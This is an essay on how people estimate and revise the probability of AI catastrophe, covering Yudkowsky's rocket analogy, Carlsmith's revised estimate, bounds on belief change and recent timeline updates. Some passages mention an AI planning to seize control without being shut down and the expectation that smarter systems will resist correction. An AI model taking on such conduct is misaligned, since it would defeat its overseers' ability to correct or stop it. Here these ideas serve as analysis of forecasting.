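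Surprises tend to harm a rocket because it needs many things to go right at once. If ten things turn out differently than the designers expected, and each has an 80 per cent chance of making no difference, a 15 per cent chance of breaking something vital and a 5 per cent chance of helping, the chance that at least one breaks something vital is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. The chance that at least one helps is about 40 per cent, but an engine that is stronger than expected doesn't mend a cracked fuel tank. Even if harm and help were equally likely, at 10 per cent each, the rocket would still have a 65 per cent chance of losing something vital. The *Transcript* of a follow-up question session uses the same reasoning to argue that a problem doesn't get solved by turning out weirder than expected, because almost all sets of actions still fail to bring about what you want.

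This gives the engineer a real reason to expect asymmetry. She has gone through every part she can think of and puts the chance of failure at 30 per cent, and she can expect the parts she hasn't thought of to raise it. Yudkowsky's estimate was already close to 100 per cent, so no q can be much higher than his r. In his case, the rocket analogy can only explain why doubts about his picture shouldn't lower the estimate by much.

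### Who is wrong about the rocket

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, was baffled by the remark. He compared Yudkowsky to an outside commentator who says the rocket is doomed for reasons Q, R and S, rather than to the engineer who says it will work for reasons A, B and C. If the commentator is wrong about one of his reasons, the rocket is more likely to work. Pope applied the same rule to himself. He thinks the evidence mostly points to alignment being easy, so learning that he had made a mistake should make him think alignment is harder than he had believed.

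Conservation of expected evidence supports Pope here. If Q is evidence of doom, then finding out that Q is false has to be evidence of safety. The principle also shows that admitting "I'm wrong about something" can't change Yudkowsky's credence in either direction, because he was already certain that he was wrong about something. Only finding out which thing he is wrong about can change it.

Pope could imagine only one position from which the inference made sense. Someone might estimate the chance of survival at one in a million before looking at any evidence, then raise it to one in ten thousand after finding encouraging evidence. If that evidence proved faulty, her estimate would fall back towards one in a million. Nothing else Yudkowsky had said suggested to Pope that he reasoned this way.

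Yudkowsky might instead hold a less strange position, that first attempts at problems like this one almost never succeed, whatever their details. He told Bankless that people who build an operating system while doubting that computer security is hard have effectively no chance of making it secure. If that is his starting point, he can give up Q, R and S and his estimate will barely change. But then the specific arguments contributed little to it, and the dispute is about whether alignment is a problem where first attempts nearly always fail, which is the default-failure question Langosco raised.

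The remark may also have been aimed at the optimists. One commenter on Pope's objection reconstructed the argument as saying that if the optimists are wrong, things turned out harder than people expected, which is usual, whereas if Yudkowsky is wrong, things turned out easier than people expected, which is unusual. The commenter found one step odd, because "people" in the second case means Yudkowsky, and outside observers overestimate difficulties fairly often.

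### Tiles and filaments

Another commenter pointed out that anyone who predicts how hard a rocket will be to build has to think of solutions as well as problems. A forecaster may see that the heat of re-entry would destroy the ship but not that somebody could invent a better heat-resistant tile. She will then be too pessimistic, which is an ordinary mistake.

The reply was that Yudkowsky meant a different mistake. It would be very odd for engineers to solve a problem by accident without noticing. Edison thought hard about what to make his filaments from, and light bulbs still didn't get tungsten filaments for decades.

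I think both sides are right, but about different stages. Before the launch, engineers can respond to what they learn. If they discover a problem with re-entry, they can look for a heat-resistant tile, and if they discover something helpful, they can use it in the design. During the flight nobody can respond, so the mechanism has its full effect. How far AI's surprises lean towards disaster therefore depends on how many of them come while people can still respond.

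Yudkowsky returned to this in 2026, in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argues that humanity gets only one try at the step that matters, because a failed superintelligence won't allow another. The discussion under the post drew on lost space probes. Viking was gone as soon as its controllers lost their only means of sending corrections. On Mars Observer, vapour built up for eleven months with no sensor to detect it.

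Critics such as Christiano had long replied that researchers can learn a great deal from earlier failures that don't kill anyone. Defenders of the post answered that Yudkowsky never denied this, and that what matters is whether people learn enough. One critic in the thread complained that the post gives no way to quantify this. Another commenter suggested grading tries by how little they resemble all the previous ones put together, which seems to me the right measure. If the final try closely resembles the one before, most surprises will already have happened in earlier tries that people survived.

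### Both sides launch a rocket

The neatest objection in that thread uses one of Yudkowsky's own examples, the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. France had only one try and failed, but Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Both sides in every war have only one try, and usually one of them wins. Having only one try therefore makes mistakes final, but it doesn't make you more likely to be the side that makes them.

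A commenter on Pope's essay said much the same about AI. Surprises could also ruin an AI's plan to seize control, because the AI has to get its attack right the first time and choose a moment when failure wouldn't get it shut down.

The rocket argument also applies to the companies building AGI. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, thinks that unknown unknowns mostly delay AGI, because pandemics, wars and similar events disrupt the supply chains it depends on. Such delays lower the chance of catastrophe by any given date.

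So everyone involved is trying something difficult for the first time, and we can use the mechanism to predict which way surprises will lean only once someone has specified whose project is the most fragile. A pessimist can say that a superintelligence would need less luck than we would. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how strong AI will be, and opponents can dispute that.

### Does machine learning behave like a rocket?

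Pope also doubts that alignment resembles rocketry or computer security. A rocket will probably fail if one component is swapped for another, whereas the components of a machine-learning system are often interchangeable. In computer security, a defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because the attackers adapt. Pope thinks a training method that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time would be close to a full solution, since nothing in the training process is trying to defeat it. He grants that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says this possibility doesn't make today's research adversarial.

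He adds two historical examples. Yudkowsky once assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to make images, were too finicky to have worked on the first try, but their inventor says they worked within a day. Learning theorists also wrongly expected very large neural networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new.

In these cases, something worked better than the experts expected, which Yudkowsky's rocket analogy implies should be rare. But the surprises were about making AI capable. An optimist can take them as a sign that the whole field is forgiving, while a pessimist can say that if powerful AI is easier to build than anyone thought, there is less time to make it safe. A tally of past surprises therefore has to record how each one changed the chance of catastrophe, as well as whether something worked.

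Such a tally is the obvious thing that could count against the rocket argument, and somebody has made a rough start on one. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong writer lc went back through the 43-point list of reasons to expect ruin that Yudkowsky published in 2022. lc still agreed with most of the points, but found that many of them lean on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" without saying how powerful that is, and that Yudkowsky was regularly the only party to these debates who made no testable predictions. According to lc, Yudkowsky's usual defence involves another rocket: you can know where it will land without being able to predict its path. lc replied that some of his opponents, Christiano above all, had predicted the path pretty well, and might simply understand the mechanics better. (One commenter objected that this was true of basically nobody but Christiano, who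 had also got some things wrong. Another disagreed, and said that several people, the commenter included, had shared Christiano's predictions.)

The complaint isn't entirely fair. Yudkowsky told Bankless that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AIs had killed a million people. A commenter also found that in September 2022 Yudkowsky bet against researchers discovering, by the end of 2026, any useful pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar to specialists in 2006. His bet lowered the market's probability to 25 per cent. Both forecasts could be proved wrong, though neither measures which way surprises lean.

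lc did offer some evidence on that. Today's AI agents mostly accept it when someone changes their instructions halfway through a task, whereas earlier theory had suggested that capable systems would resist. One commenter thought it was too early to tell, and expected systems to become more coherent as they get smarter, which would make them harder to correct. Perhaps so. But if nothing that weaker systems do can count against the claim that surprises lean towards disaster, then nothing they do can count for it, and the argument rests on the analogy alone.

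### Looking harder on one side

Sempere's main complaint is that a small and intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against. This is part of why he distrusts estimates such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070; his own figure was about 10 per cent. In a conversation he quotes from his forecasting group, somebody compares the situation to Christian theology. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so the arguments will seem to favour it whether or not it is true. Likewise, a person whose first reaction to the case for AI doom is that the chance must be one in a million will do something else rather than spend years becoming its leading critic.

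A blog post that Sempere recommends shows how this can happen without anyone behaving badly. Suppose the case for some claim has five steps, and at each step 80 per cent of people find the reasoning good enough to carry on. Of a thousand people who start, 410 reach the last step and 328 accept it. So four in five of those who have heard the whole case believe it, although only a third of the original thousand do. Whichever step a sceptic stopped at, four people in five think she was wrong to stop there, so believers will find that each objection they meet fails to convince most people. This would happen even if the claim were false.

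Cowen remarks that destruction is easier to describe than what holds a society together. This would tilt what people find further toward destruction, even if both sides searched equally hard.

Yudkowsky makes the opposite charge. He thinks the people building AI haven't run into the real problems of alignment, aren't trying to get ahead of them, and are waiting until they can no longer ignore them. He told Bankless that the jobs of some of their chief executives depend on not caring. One reply to Sempere made a milder version of this charge, saying that people have put plenty of effort into arguing against AI doom, but mostly the kind needed to win a casual argument at work or write an opinion column. Even Pope partly agrees. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that outsiders rarely learn the private vocabulary of a small group with odd beliefs, so they attack the conclusion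 in general terms without addressing the actual arguments.

Both criticisms can be right, since Sempere argues that the pessimists' list has too few reasons for hope and Yudkowsky argues that the optimists' list has too few dangers. If both are right, there are grounds to lower an estimate that came from the pessimists and to raise one that came from a company's press office.

### Ten considerations on each side

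Suppose ten considerations make catastrophe more likely and ten make it less likely, and searchers have found six of the first kind and three of the second. That leaves four of the first kind and seven of the second still to be found. For simplicity, suppose also that the considerations are independent and equally strong, so that each one multiplies or divides the odds of catastrophe by 1.5. Before hearing any of them, a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4.

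If she counts only what the searchers have found, three considerations for catastrophe remain after the rest cancel. The odds become 1.5³ × 1/4, or about 0.84, and her credence is 46 per cent. But if she knows that there are ten on each side, she knows they all cancel, and her credence should already be 20 per cent. The table shows her credence as the search goes on.

| Found for catastrophe | Found against | Still to find (for, against) | Credence from the finds alone | Credence corrected at the start |
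|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 4, 7 | 46% | 20% |
| 7 | 5 | 3, 5 | 36% | 20% |
| 8 | 7 | 2, 3 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 0, 0 | 20% | 20% |

In both columns, most of the arguments found later favour safety. The forecaster who counts only the arguments found so far gets steadily less worried. She could have predicted this, so she was too worried to begin with. The forecaster who corrected at the start hears the same seven reassuring arguments and doesn't change her estimate, because she had already allowed for them.

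The size of the correction depends on how many considerations exist, which nobody knows. Suppose the searchers found six of the ten considerations that exist on the catastrophe side. The three they found on the safety side might be most of the considerations there or only a small part of them.

| Share of the safety considerations found | Total that exist | Credence given all of them |
|---|---|---|
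| 60% | 5 | 65% |
| 50% | 6 | 56% |
| 43% | 7 | 46% |
| 30% | 10 | 20% |

The top row assumes a perfectly even search, and it raises her credence from 46 to 65 per cent, because if people find considerations at the same rate on both sides, the ones they haven't found will lean the same way as the ones they have. In the second row the search was lopsided in favour of doom, as Sempere says, and correcting for it still raises the estimate. The correction lowers the estimate only if the searchers missed more than four considerations on the safety side, because they missed four on the doom side. So whether a harder search for dangers is a reason to lower a forecast depends on how much harder people looked and how much is left to find.

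The reply to Sempere is right that even if people put ten times as much effort into looking for reasons to worry as into looking for reassurances, the imbalance matters much less after a thousand arguments have been found than after ten. If the larger effort has found 95 per cent of the dangers and the smaller one has found 90 per cent of the reassurances, there is little left to correct for.

Now suppose the forecaster is unsure how lopsided the search was. She gives 80 per cent to the bottom row, a badly lopsided search, and 20 per cent to the top row, an even one. Her credence in catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.655, or 29.1 per cent. The next consideration found will probably favour safety, since the chance of that is 7/11 if the search was lopsided and 2/6 if it was even, which averages out at 58 per cent. A reassuring find would make her surer that the search was lopsided and lower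 her credence in catastrophe to 25.3 per cent. An alarming find, which has a 42 per cent chance, would raise it to 34.3 per cent. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, is again 29.1 per cent. Although she expects good news, she has no reason to lower her credence in advance, because good news would lower it by less than four points and bad news would raise it by more than five.

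### Signs of a lopsided search

The forecaster needs some basis for the 80 per cent. One could come from a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of a second catch are marked. The same method can be applied to arguments if two people search for them separately. If each finds six reasons to expect catastrophe and five are on both lists, there are probably about 6 × 6 ÷ 5, or seven, in all, and together they have found seven. If each finds three reasons for hope and only one is on both lists, there are probably about nine, of which they have found five. That would show that more reasons for hope than for catastrophe remain to be found. The method works badly if the two people have read the same essays, since their lists will overlap for that reason alone.

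A direct test would be to pay able people to spend a year on the neglected side. If they found nothing new, that would be evidence against Sempere. Someone in Sempere's group suspected that sceptics who were made to work on their case for years would end up with a far more competitive one. lc's review is a small version of this test. lc expected to find as much fault with Yudkowsky's critics as with Yudkowsky, but came away with a distinctly worse opinion of Yudkowsky's list. Commenters then attacked many of lc's objections, and lc agreed to remove one, so a test should count only the arguments that survive a reply.

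Researchers could also test the effect of the five-step filter by choosing people at random, having them hear the whole argument and the best replies, and comparing their credences with those of people who reached the end of the argument on their own. A large gap would mean that the agreement among insiders came mostly from selection.

Sempere offers a piece of evidence that is harder to interpret. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, often become more worried about AI, and he thinks social pressure explains much of the change. His critic thinks people need time and company to take such a strange idea seriously at all. Both explanations predict that worry will rise after a move, but they predict different results if the same people later spend a year among equally well-informed sceptics, since someone who had weighed the arguments properly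 ought to keep most of her worry.

A short list of known dangers can also mean that the people who found others kept quiet. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post reported that at least two people had worked out, before Chernobyl, how that type of reactor could explode in the circumstances in which it did. Their reports were classified, the fix was judged too expensive, and the explosion still surprised the operators. If AI companies withhold unwelcome results in the same way, the public list is missing dangers, and the correction goes the other way.

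As with model error, a forecaster should make this correction only once. A commenter who worked at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, told Sempere that worries like his had already helped lower the commenter's estimate to about 5 per cent, so Sempere's readers shouldn't lower that figure again for the same worries.

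## Joe Carlsmith's revised estimate and the limits on predictable change

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was also about 5 per cent, and he has since explained why he came to think it too low. It was his credence that power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The first of the six probabilities he multiplied was 65 per cent. That was his chance that people would by then be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion. Dividing the total by this first step gives the risk he was assigning to a world with such systems:

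0.05 ÷ 0.65 = 0.077

Carlsmith's original estimates implied that he was about 92 per cent sure humanity would be all right even if people could build highly capable AI systems. But when he imagined facing billions of machines more capable than any human, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8 per cent risk would justify. Fairly soon after publishing, he decided that his overall estimate of about 5 per cent was too low, and a May 2022 note in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* raises it to more than 10 per cent.

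If Carlsmith had become certain that people would be able to build these systems by 2070, and had left the other steps alone, his estimate would have risen only to 7.7 per cent. To pass 10 per cent, he had to raise his probability of catastrophe given such systems. If he still put the chance of being able to build them by 2070 at 65 per cent, that probability had to double, to more than 15 per cent.

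Carlsmith revised his estimate because he noticed that two of his existing beliefs conflicted, not because of ignorance. The risk his report implied didn't match the credence he expected to have once advanced AI existed. By conservation of expected evidence, his present credence should have equalled the average of the credences he expected to hold later. The 2021 report already lists two general doubts. One is that its story is a very specific way for things to go, and such stories about the future are usually wrong. The other is that Carlsmith's friends and colleagues are people who worry about AI. He had tried to allow for both doubts in the 5 per cent.

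The theorem doesn't determine which of the two Carlsmith should change. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise it in advance. Carlsmith could have discounted his future fear in the same way and kept the 5 per cent, but he chose to trust his future self, who will have seen much more. He says he would also defer to that self if it turned out to be calmer. He admits that he may have received some worrying evidence between the two estimates, and that he can't say how much of the rise it justified.

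### Smelling the gas from a distance

Carlsmith blames the mismatch on a gap between his head and his gut. He compares himself to a young man setting off for the First World War, who would have agreed that the trenches were going to be awful and still had no real sense of it. In 2023, when GPT-6 was years away, he turned the problem into a sum. Suppose you think there is an 80 per cent chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, your credence in catastrophe will be 50 per cent, and if it isn't, 10 per cent. Your credence today should then be

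0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

Somebody whose gut isn't taking part will guess lower. She might say 20 per cent if GPT-6 is scary and 10 per cent if it isn't, which makes 18 per cent today. If she would in fact be at 50 per cent on seeing a scary GPT-6, she has misjudged herself, and a bookmaker could profit. She would agree now that, if GPT-6 turns out scary, she will sell him for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because she expects the ticket to be worth only $20 to her by then. When the day comes it is worth $50 to her, and she has to part with it for $30. (The example assumes that somebody could collect.)

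### Knowing the direction without knowing the average

Like the analyst who had seen five successes in a row, a rational person can often predict which way her credence will move. Carlsmith says people commonly deny this, and he gives a more extreme case. If you are 99 per cent sure that Trump has won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will settle it, you can be 99 per cent sure that your credence is about to rise. That gives you no reason to raise it now, because the 99 per cent chance of a one-point rise is exactly balanced by the 1 per cent chance of a 99-point fall.

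The GPT-6 calculation works the same way. Someone whose estimate is 42 per cent has an 80 per cent chance of raising it by eight points and a 20 per cent chance of lowering it by thirty-two.

New evidence is usually more likely to strengthen a belief than to weaken it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is improbable should therefore generally expect the evidence to reassure her, and if she expects to be more worried in five years, she should ask why she isn't more worried now. Carlsmith thinks his old estimate of 5 per cent would have failed this check.

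There are exceptions, and Carlsmith credits a good one to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so one mile down. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8 per cent. There is an 80 per cent chance that you will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and your credence will then rise to 10 per cent. You expect to become more worried about dying, even though you think it probably won't happen, and your reasoning is sound.

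The expected rise is small, however. If you pass the place where the sign should have been and your estimate is now 50 per cent, your earlier figures didn't reflect what you thought about waterfalls. Similarly, someone with Carlsmith's original numbers could expect her estimate to rise from 5 per cent towards 7.7 as it became clear that the systems were coming, but that news alone couldn't raise it to 15.

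### One chance in x

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how much a credence can be expected to grow. Suppose your credence is p, and you think there is a chance a that it will at some point reach x times p. Imagine writing down your credence at the first moment this happens or, if it never does, at the very end. By the theorem, the number you write down must average p. With chance a it is at least xp, and otherwise it is at least zero, so

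p ≥ a × xp, and therefore a ≤ 1/x

A rational person should never think it more than 50 per cent likely that their credence in an AI catastrophe will ever double, or more than 10 per cent likely that it will ever grow tenfold. For someone nearly certain of catastrophe, the same limits apply to their credence that it won't happen.

| Credence in catastrophe today | Later credence | Highest chance of ever getting there |
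|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% | 0.2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.00002% | 1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 5% | 10% | 1 in 2 |
| 98% | 50% | 1 in 25 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 1 in 100 |

The top two rows start from the philosopher David Thorstad's figure of one in five million. (Carlsmith reports that Thorstad now considers even this too high, and doubts that anyone is in a position to make such estimates.) Anyone who holds this credence has to be 99.998 per cent sure that no experiment, accident or argument, including arguments nobody has thought of yet, will ever bring her to 1 per cent. Someone who rejects every known argument for AI catastrophe may still find it hard to be that sure about the unknown ones, and if she isn't, her credence doesn't take them into account.

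Carlsmith describes mistakes a sceptic might make. Suppose she had watched AI improve and thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be as impressive as it is. Seeing it can at most double her credence in catastrophe, from 0.00002 to 0.00004 per cent, so even slight alarm would be unjustified. Another sceptic says he will stay below one in a thousand until a leading scientific journal publishes the case for doom. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that within ten years, and that it would take him above 1 per cent, he should already be above one in a thousand.

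The bottom rows apply to the pessimists. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 98 per cent, the figure associated with Yudkowsky, can allow at most a 4 per cent chance of ever coming to think that survival is 50 per cent likely.

The limit applies only to rises. Someone at 10 per cent can think it 60 per cent likely that she will drop to 5, if she would otherwise rise to 17.5, because 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 17.5 = 10. People with low estimates can therefore expect their credences to halve repeatedly. A small credence that keeps doubling is a sign that something went wrong near the start.

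Perhaps only the number was wrong. Carlsmith imagines an interviewer demanding the probability that the next president will be a potato. The interviewee says one in 10⁵⁰ and then, on reflection, one in 10⁴⁰. Under the 1/x limit, a rise that large should have had at most a one-in-ten-billion chance, but he had only picked a different tiny number. The limit applies to credences that people really hold and to their real expectations about how those credences might change, and few people have either at the level of one in a million. Carlsmith therefore advises against using the limit to defend an old estimate. A sceptic who finds that she now believes 20 per cent shouldn't lower that figure to make it fit her earlier one. She should say "oops", as he did. According to the fourth row of the table, he should have been at most 50 per cent sure in 2021 that his estimate would ever double, and it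 doubled in about a year.

### How much movement is normal

The theorem also implies how much a credence should move in total, on average. If we square every change in a person's credence until the question is settled and add up the squares, the sum should average p(1 − p), where p is the credence she began with.

To see why, compare her first credence with her last. Each change averages zero whatever came before it, so the cross terms drop out when she squares the total change, and the average square of the total equals the sum of the average squares of the steps. Her last credence is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance from where she began is therefore

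p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this relationship into a statistical test. A 2019 version of the paper illustrates it with two tosses of a fair coin. Your credence that both will land heads starts at 25 per cent. If the first toss is heads, your credence rises to 50 per cent and then goes to 100 or 0, and the squared changes add up to 5/16. If the first is tails, it drops straight to 0, and the sum is 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

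In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa applied the idea to AI. Starting from a credence of 50 per cent, the squared changes should add up to 0.25 on average. A one-point change contributes 0.0001, so a person who always moves by one point should expect to do so 2,500 times before she knows the answer. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five changes a week. The expected number is 1,600 from a credence of 20 per cent and 99 from 1 per cent. Kwa thought real evidence would be lumpier, but still expected an ideal forecaster's estimate to move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

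A reader named Lawrence replied that the number of changes needed depends on their size. If evidence comes in ten-point jumps, the same sum needs only 25 of them. He also described someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50 per cent and thinks that, if it comes, it will come without warning and is equally likely in any week of the next ten years. Her credence falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, but in half the futures she imagines, it jumps to 100 per cent on the day of the catastrophe. She may go ten years without a single one-point change and still be coherent, because nearly all her expected movement comes from that jump. Some pessimists describe AI risk in roughly this way, with everything looking fine until a sudden catastrophe.

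Kwa and Lawrence eventually agreed that this no-warning model almost never describes a sufficiently smart agent. A new AI model brings test scores, then public use, then months of safety research, and each can change a forecast a little. Superforecasters make many small changes, and rounding these changes into a few large ones makes their forecasts of near-term events worse. The two also agreed that people shouldn't try to change their forecasts by one point every week.

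An estimate can also move too much. One of Kwa's readers said that his estimate often moved by five points within one to three weeks. He should expect about 100 moves of that size over ten years, but he was on course for between 170 and 520. He attributed most of the movement to thinking about the question rather than to news. Carlsmith says his view swings too. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom sounds absurdly specific to him. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, said that year that his estimate also oscillates (Wright, 2026, *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*).

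Under the 1/x limit, a coherent person should not expect her estimate to keep swinging between the same two values. If it is 20 per cent, she can give at most a two in three chance to its ever reaching 30, and once it is at 30 she can give at most a seven in eight chance to its ever returning to 20. The chance of ten round trips is then below half a per cent. Grace attributes such swings to people holding only part of the evidence in mind at once, and a different part each day. If so, the swings don't reflect new evidence about AI, and a person's average over several months is a better guide to what she thinks than her answer on any one day.

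It is much harder to tell from one person's record alone that her estimates are incoherent. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a coherent person starts at 50 per cent, the squares of her changes have less than a 5 per cent chance of adding up to more than about 2.1, and they suspect that the true cut-off is near 1.3. Even the version of Kwa's reader whose estimate moves most, by five points every week for ten years, would only just reach 1.3.

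Their main test pools many forecasts and doesn't need the questions to be settled, which matters for AI. Over any period, the average sum of squared changes should equal the average fall in p(1 − p), so people should change their minds only as much as they become surer. They applied the test to forecasts that more than three thousand people made of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20 per cent more movement than there should have been. In prices on a large betting exchange, the two quantities were close to equal once they removed the high-frequency noise. A later paper, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), adds that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. If that holds for AI, people are likely to overreact to each week's news and underreact to the rare development that ought to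 change their minds.

### When a run in one direction is a fault

Many people who follow AI have grown steadily more worried, and hardly ever less. Yudkowsky once remarked that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending your life watching other people slowly move towards positions you reached six years earlier. He advises moving straight to the position you expect to end up holding, which is often right. If you had one specific reason for thinking dangerous AI impossible and it turns out to be false, raising your estimate by a percentage point or two a month only delays a change you already have reason to make.

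*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes a case in which it is correct for credence to creep upwards. Somebody believes that AI will destroy us unless a researcher solves alignment. Each month without a solution leaves less time to find one, so her credence in catastrophe edges up, but it will collapse if a solution appears. Suppose she gives each of the next ten years a 10 per cent chance of bringing the solution and expects catastrophe if none of them does. Her credence starts at 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Without a solution, it rises to 39 per cent after one year, 59 per cent after five and 90 per cent after nine. Jumping to 90 per cent at the start would have been a mistake, because there was a 61 per cent chance that a solution would arrive within those nine years.

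Augenblick and Rabin use the same pattern in an example where a politician wins if he reaches election day without a gaffe. They use it to show that one long series of tiny changes in someone's beliefs cannot prove that the person reasons badly.

When a run of updates in one direction does come from a mistake, jumping to where the run is heading may be the wrong fix. A commenter on the same post imagined hearing several acquaintances announce, one after another, that they had started to believe something. If they are all relying on the same piece of evidence, updating a little on each announcement, which seems reasonable, adds up to more than that evidence justifies, and the right response is to reverse some of the updates. Much of the worry about AI, and much of the dismissal of it, spreads this way from friend to friend.

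One reader of Carlsmith's argument raised a different objection, about things that change slowly. Macroeconomists have puzzled over charts of successive interest-rate forecasts, in which markets seem to revise their predictions in the same direction year after year. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson have argued that sensible learning can produce this pattern. If the long-run level of interest rates drifts, a low reading may reflect a temporary dip or a lasting shift, so a good forecaster adjusts her estimate only part of the way each time. If the shift was lasting, she will look slow in hindsight.

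The pace of AI progress may be a case of this kind. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that progress has permanently sped up and that it hasn't. Each year has a 70 per cent chance of being fast if progress has sped up, and a 30 per cent chance if it hasn't. Three fast years in a row raise her credence in a lasting speed-up from 50 per cent to 70, then 84, then 93. A critic looking back will ask why she didn't go straight to 93. But after the first fast year she could be only 58 per cent sure that the next would be fast, and a slow one would have sent her back to 50.

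A run of updates in the same direction is therefore only weak evidence that someone updates too slowly. The evidence is stronger if the same person shows runs on many unrelated questions and her early forecasts turn out too cautious, because one slow-moving trend could not explain that pattern. For a single question, a better test is to ask her, before the next piece of news, what her credence will be if the news goes one way and what it will be if it goes the other. If both answers are higher than her present credence, that credence is too low, and she can raise it immediately.

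Other people moving towards your estimate doesn't prove you were right either. Suppose ten events each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, and you say 99 per cent while everyone else says 90. If nine of them happen, the consensus will have moved towards your number nine times, but your average squared error will still be larger than everyone else's, 0.098 against 0.090, because you were more confident about the one that didn't happen.

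### GPT-6 arrives

Carlsmith's example is no longer hypothetical. By 24 October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra among the models that a new Chinese system had outscored on one index. Anyone who wrote down two conditional credences in 2023 can now check which one applies and whether it matches what she now believes.

The best-known public estimates don't show how anyone's view has changed, because they are single estimates from two different people. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Wright also reports an estimate of 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it dates from 2023. Scott Alexander has given two estimates, first 33 per cent and later 20. The later one covers a narrower claim, but he seems to have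 grown less worried during three years of rapid progress, the opposite of the pattern Carlsmith feared.

A probability estimate is more informative when it comes with conditional estimates, because the person giving it has committed to how she will revise it if those conditions are met. Harford asks why people don't simply make a number up, and Wright's title calls the numbers vibes. Both have a point about estimates given without conditional ones.

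The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the best-documented record of revisions, but it forecasts dates, not catastrophe. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again.

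The big jump came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a figure that high by November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 per cent chance that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

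The last three revisions moved towards earlier dates, but the one before them moved towards later dates. Within a year, Lifland's own median for AI that outperforms experts had gone from 2032 to 2031, then to 2033 and 2035. The squared-change test doesn't work on dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that it fails for forecasts of a quantity with no fixed limits, because a coherent forecaster's expected value can move back and forth by any amount. Medians are even less constrained, since conservation of expected evidence doesn't require a median to stay the same even on average.

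The theorem does apply to the probability of an event by a given date. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gives Kokotajlo's earlier chance of expert-beating AI by the end of 2027 as 23 per cent, down from 25. If he is now at the top of the group's range, his credence has grown 2.8-fold, which he should have thought at most 35 per cent likely. That is surprising but hardly a reason to fault him, particularly after an observation to which his model had given a very low probability. The 4 per cent was in any case a probability within the model. By searching for what the model got wrong, Lifland and colleagues are belatedly estimating how far to trust it.

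If AI systems are equally dangerous whenever they arrive, expecting them sooner greatly raises the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 but hardly changes the probability that one ever happens. Someone with Carlsmith's 2021 numbers who learned that the systems were certain to arrive before 2070 would raise her probability of catastrophe to 7.7 per cent. To go higher, she would need a reason to think that an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one. Lifland and colleagues offer one. They say that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. METR's measurement of speed doesn't show whether companies could catch up in the time left, because that is a question about alignment.

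## A die with hidden faces, and whether unknown considerations cancel

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) asks how likely a six-sided die is to come up a star when you have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance is at least 1/6, because of the star you have seen, and at most 4/6, because of the two blanks. Anything more exact depends on what you think is on the hidden faces.

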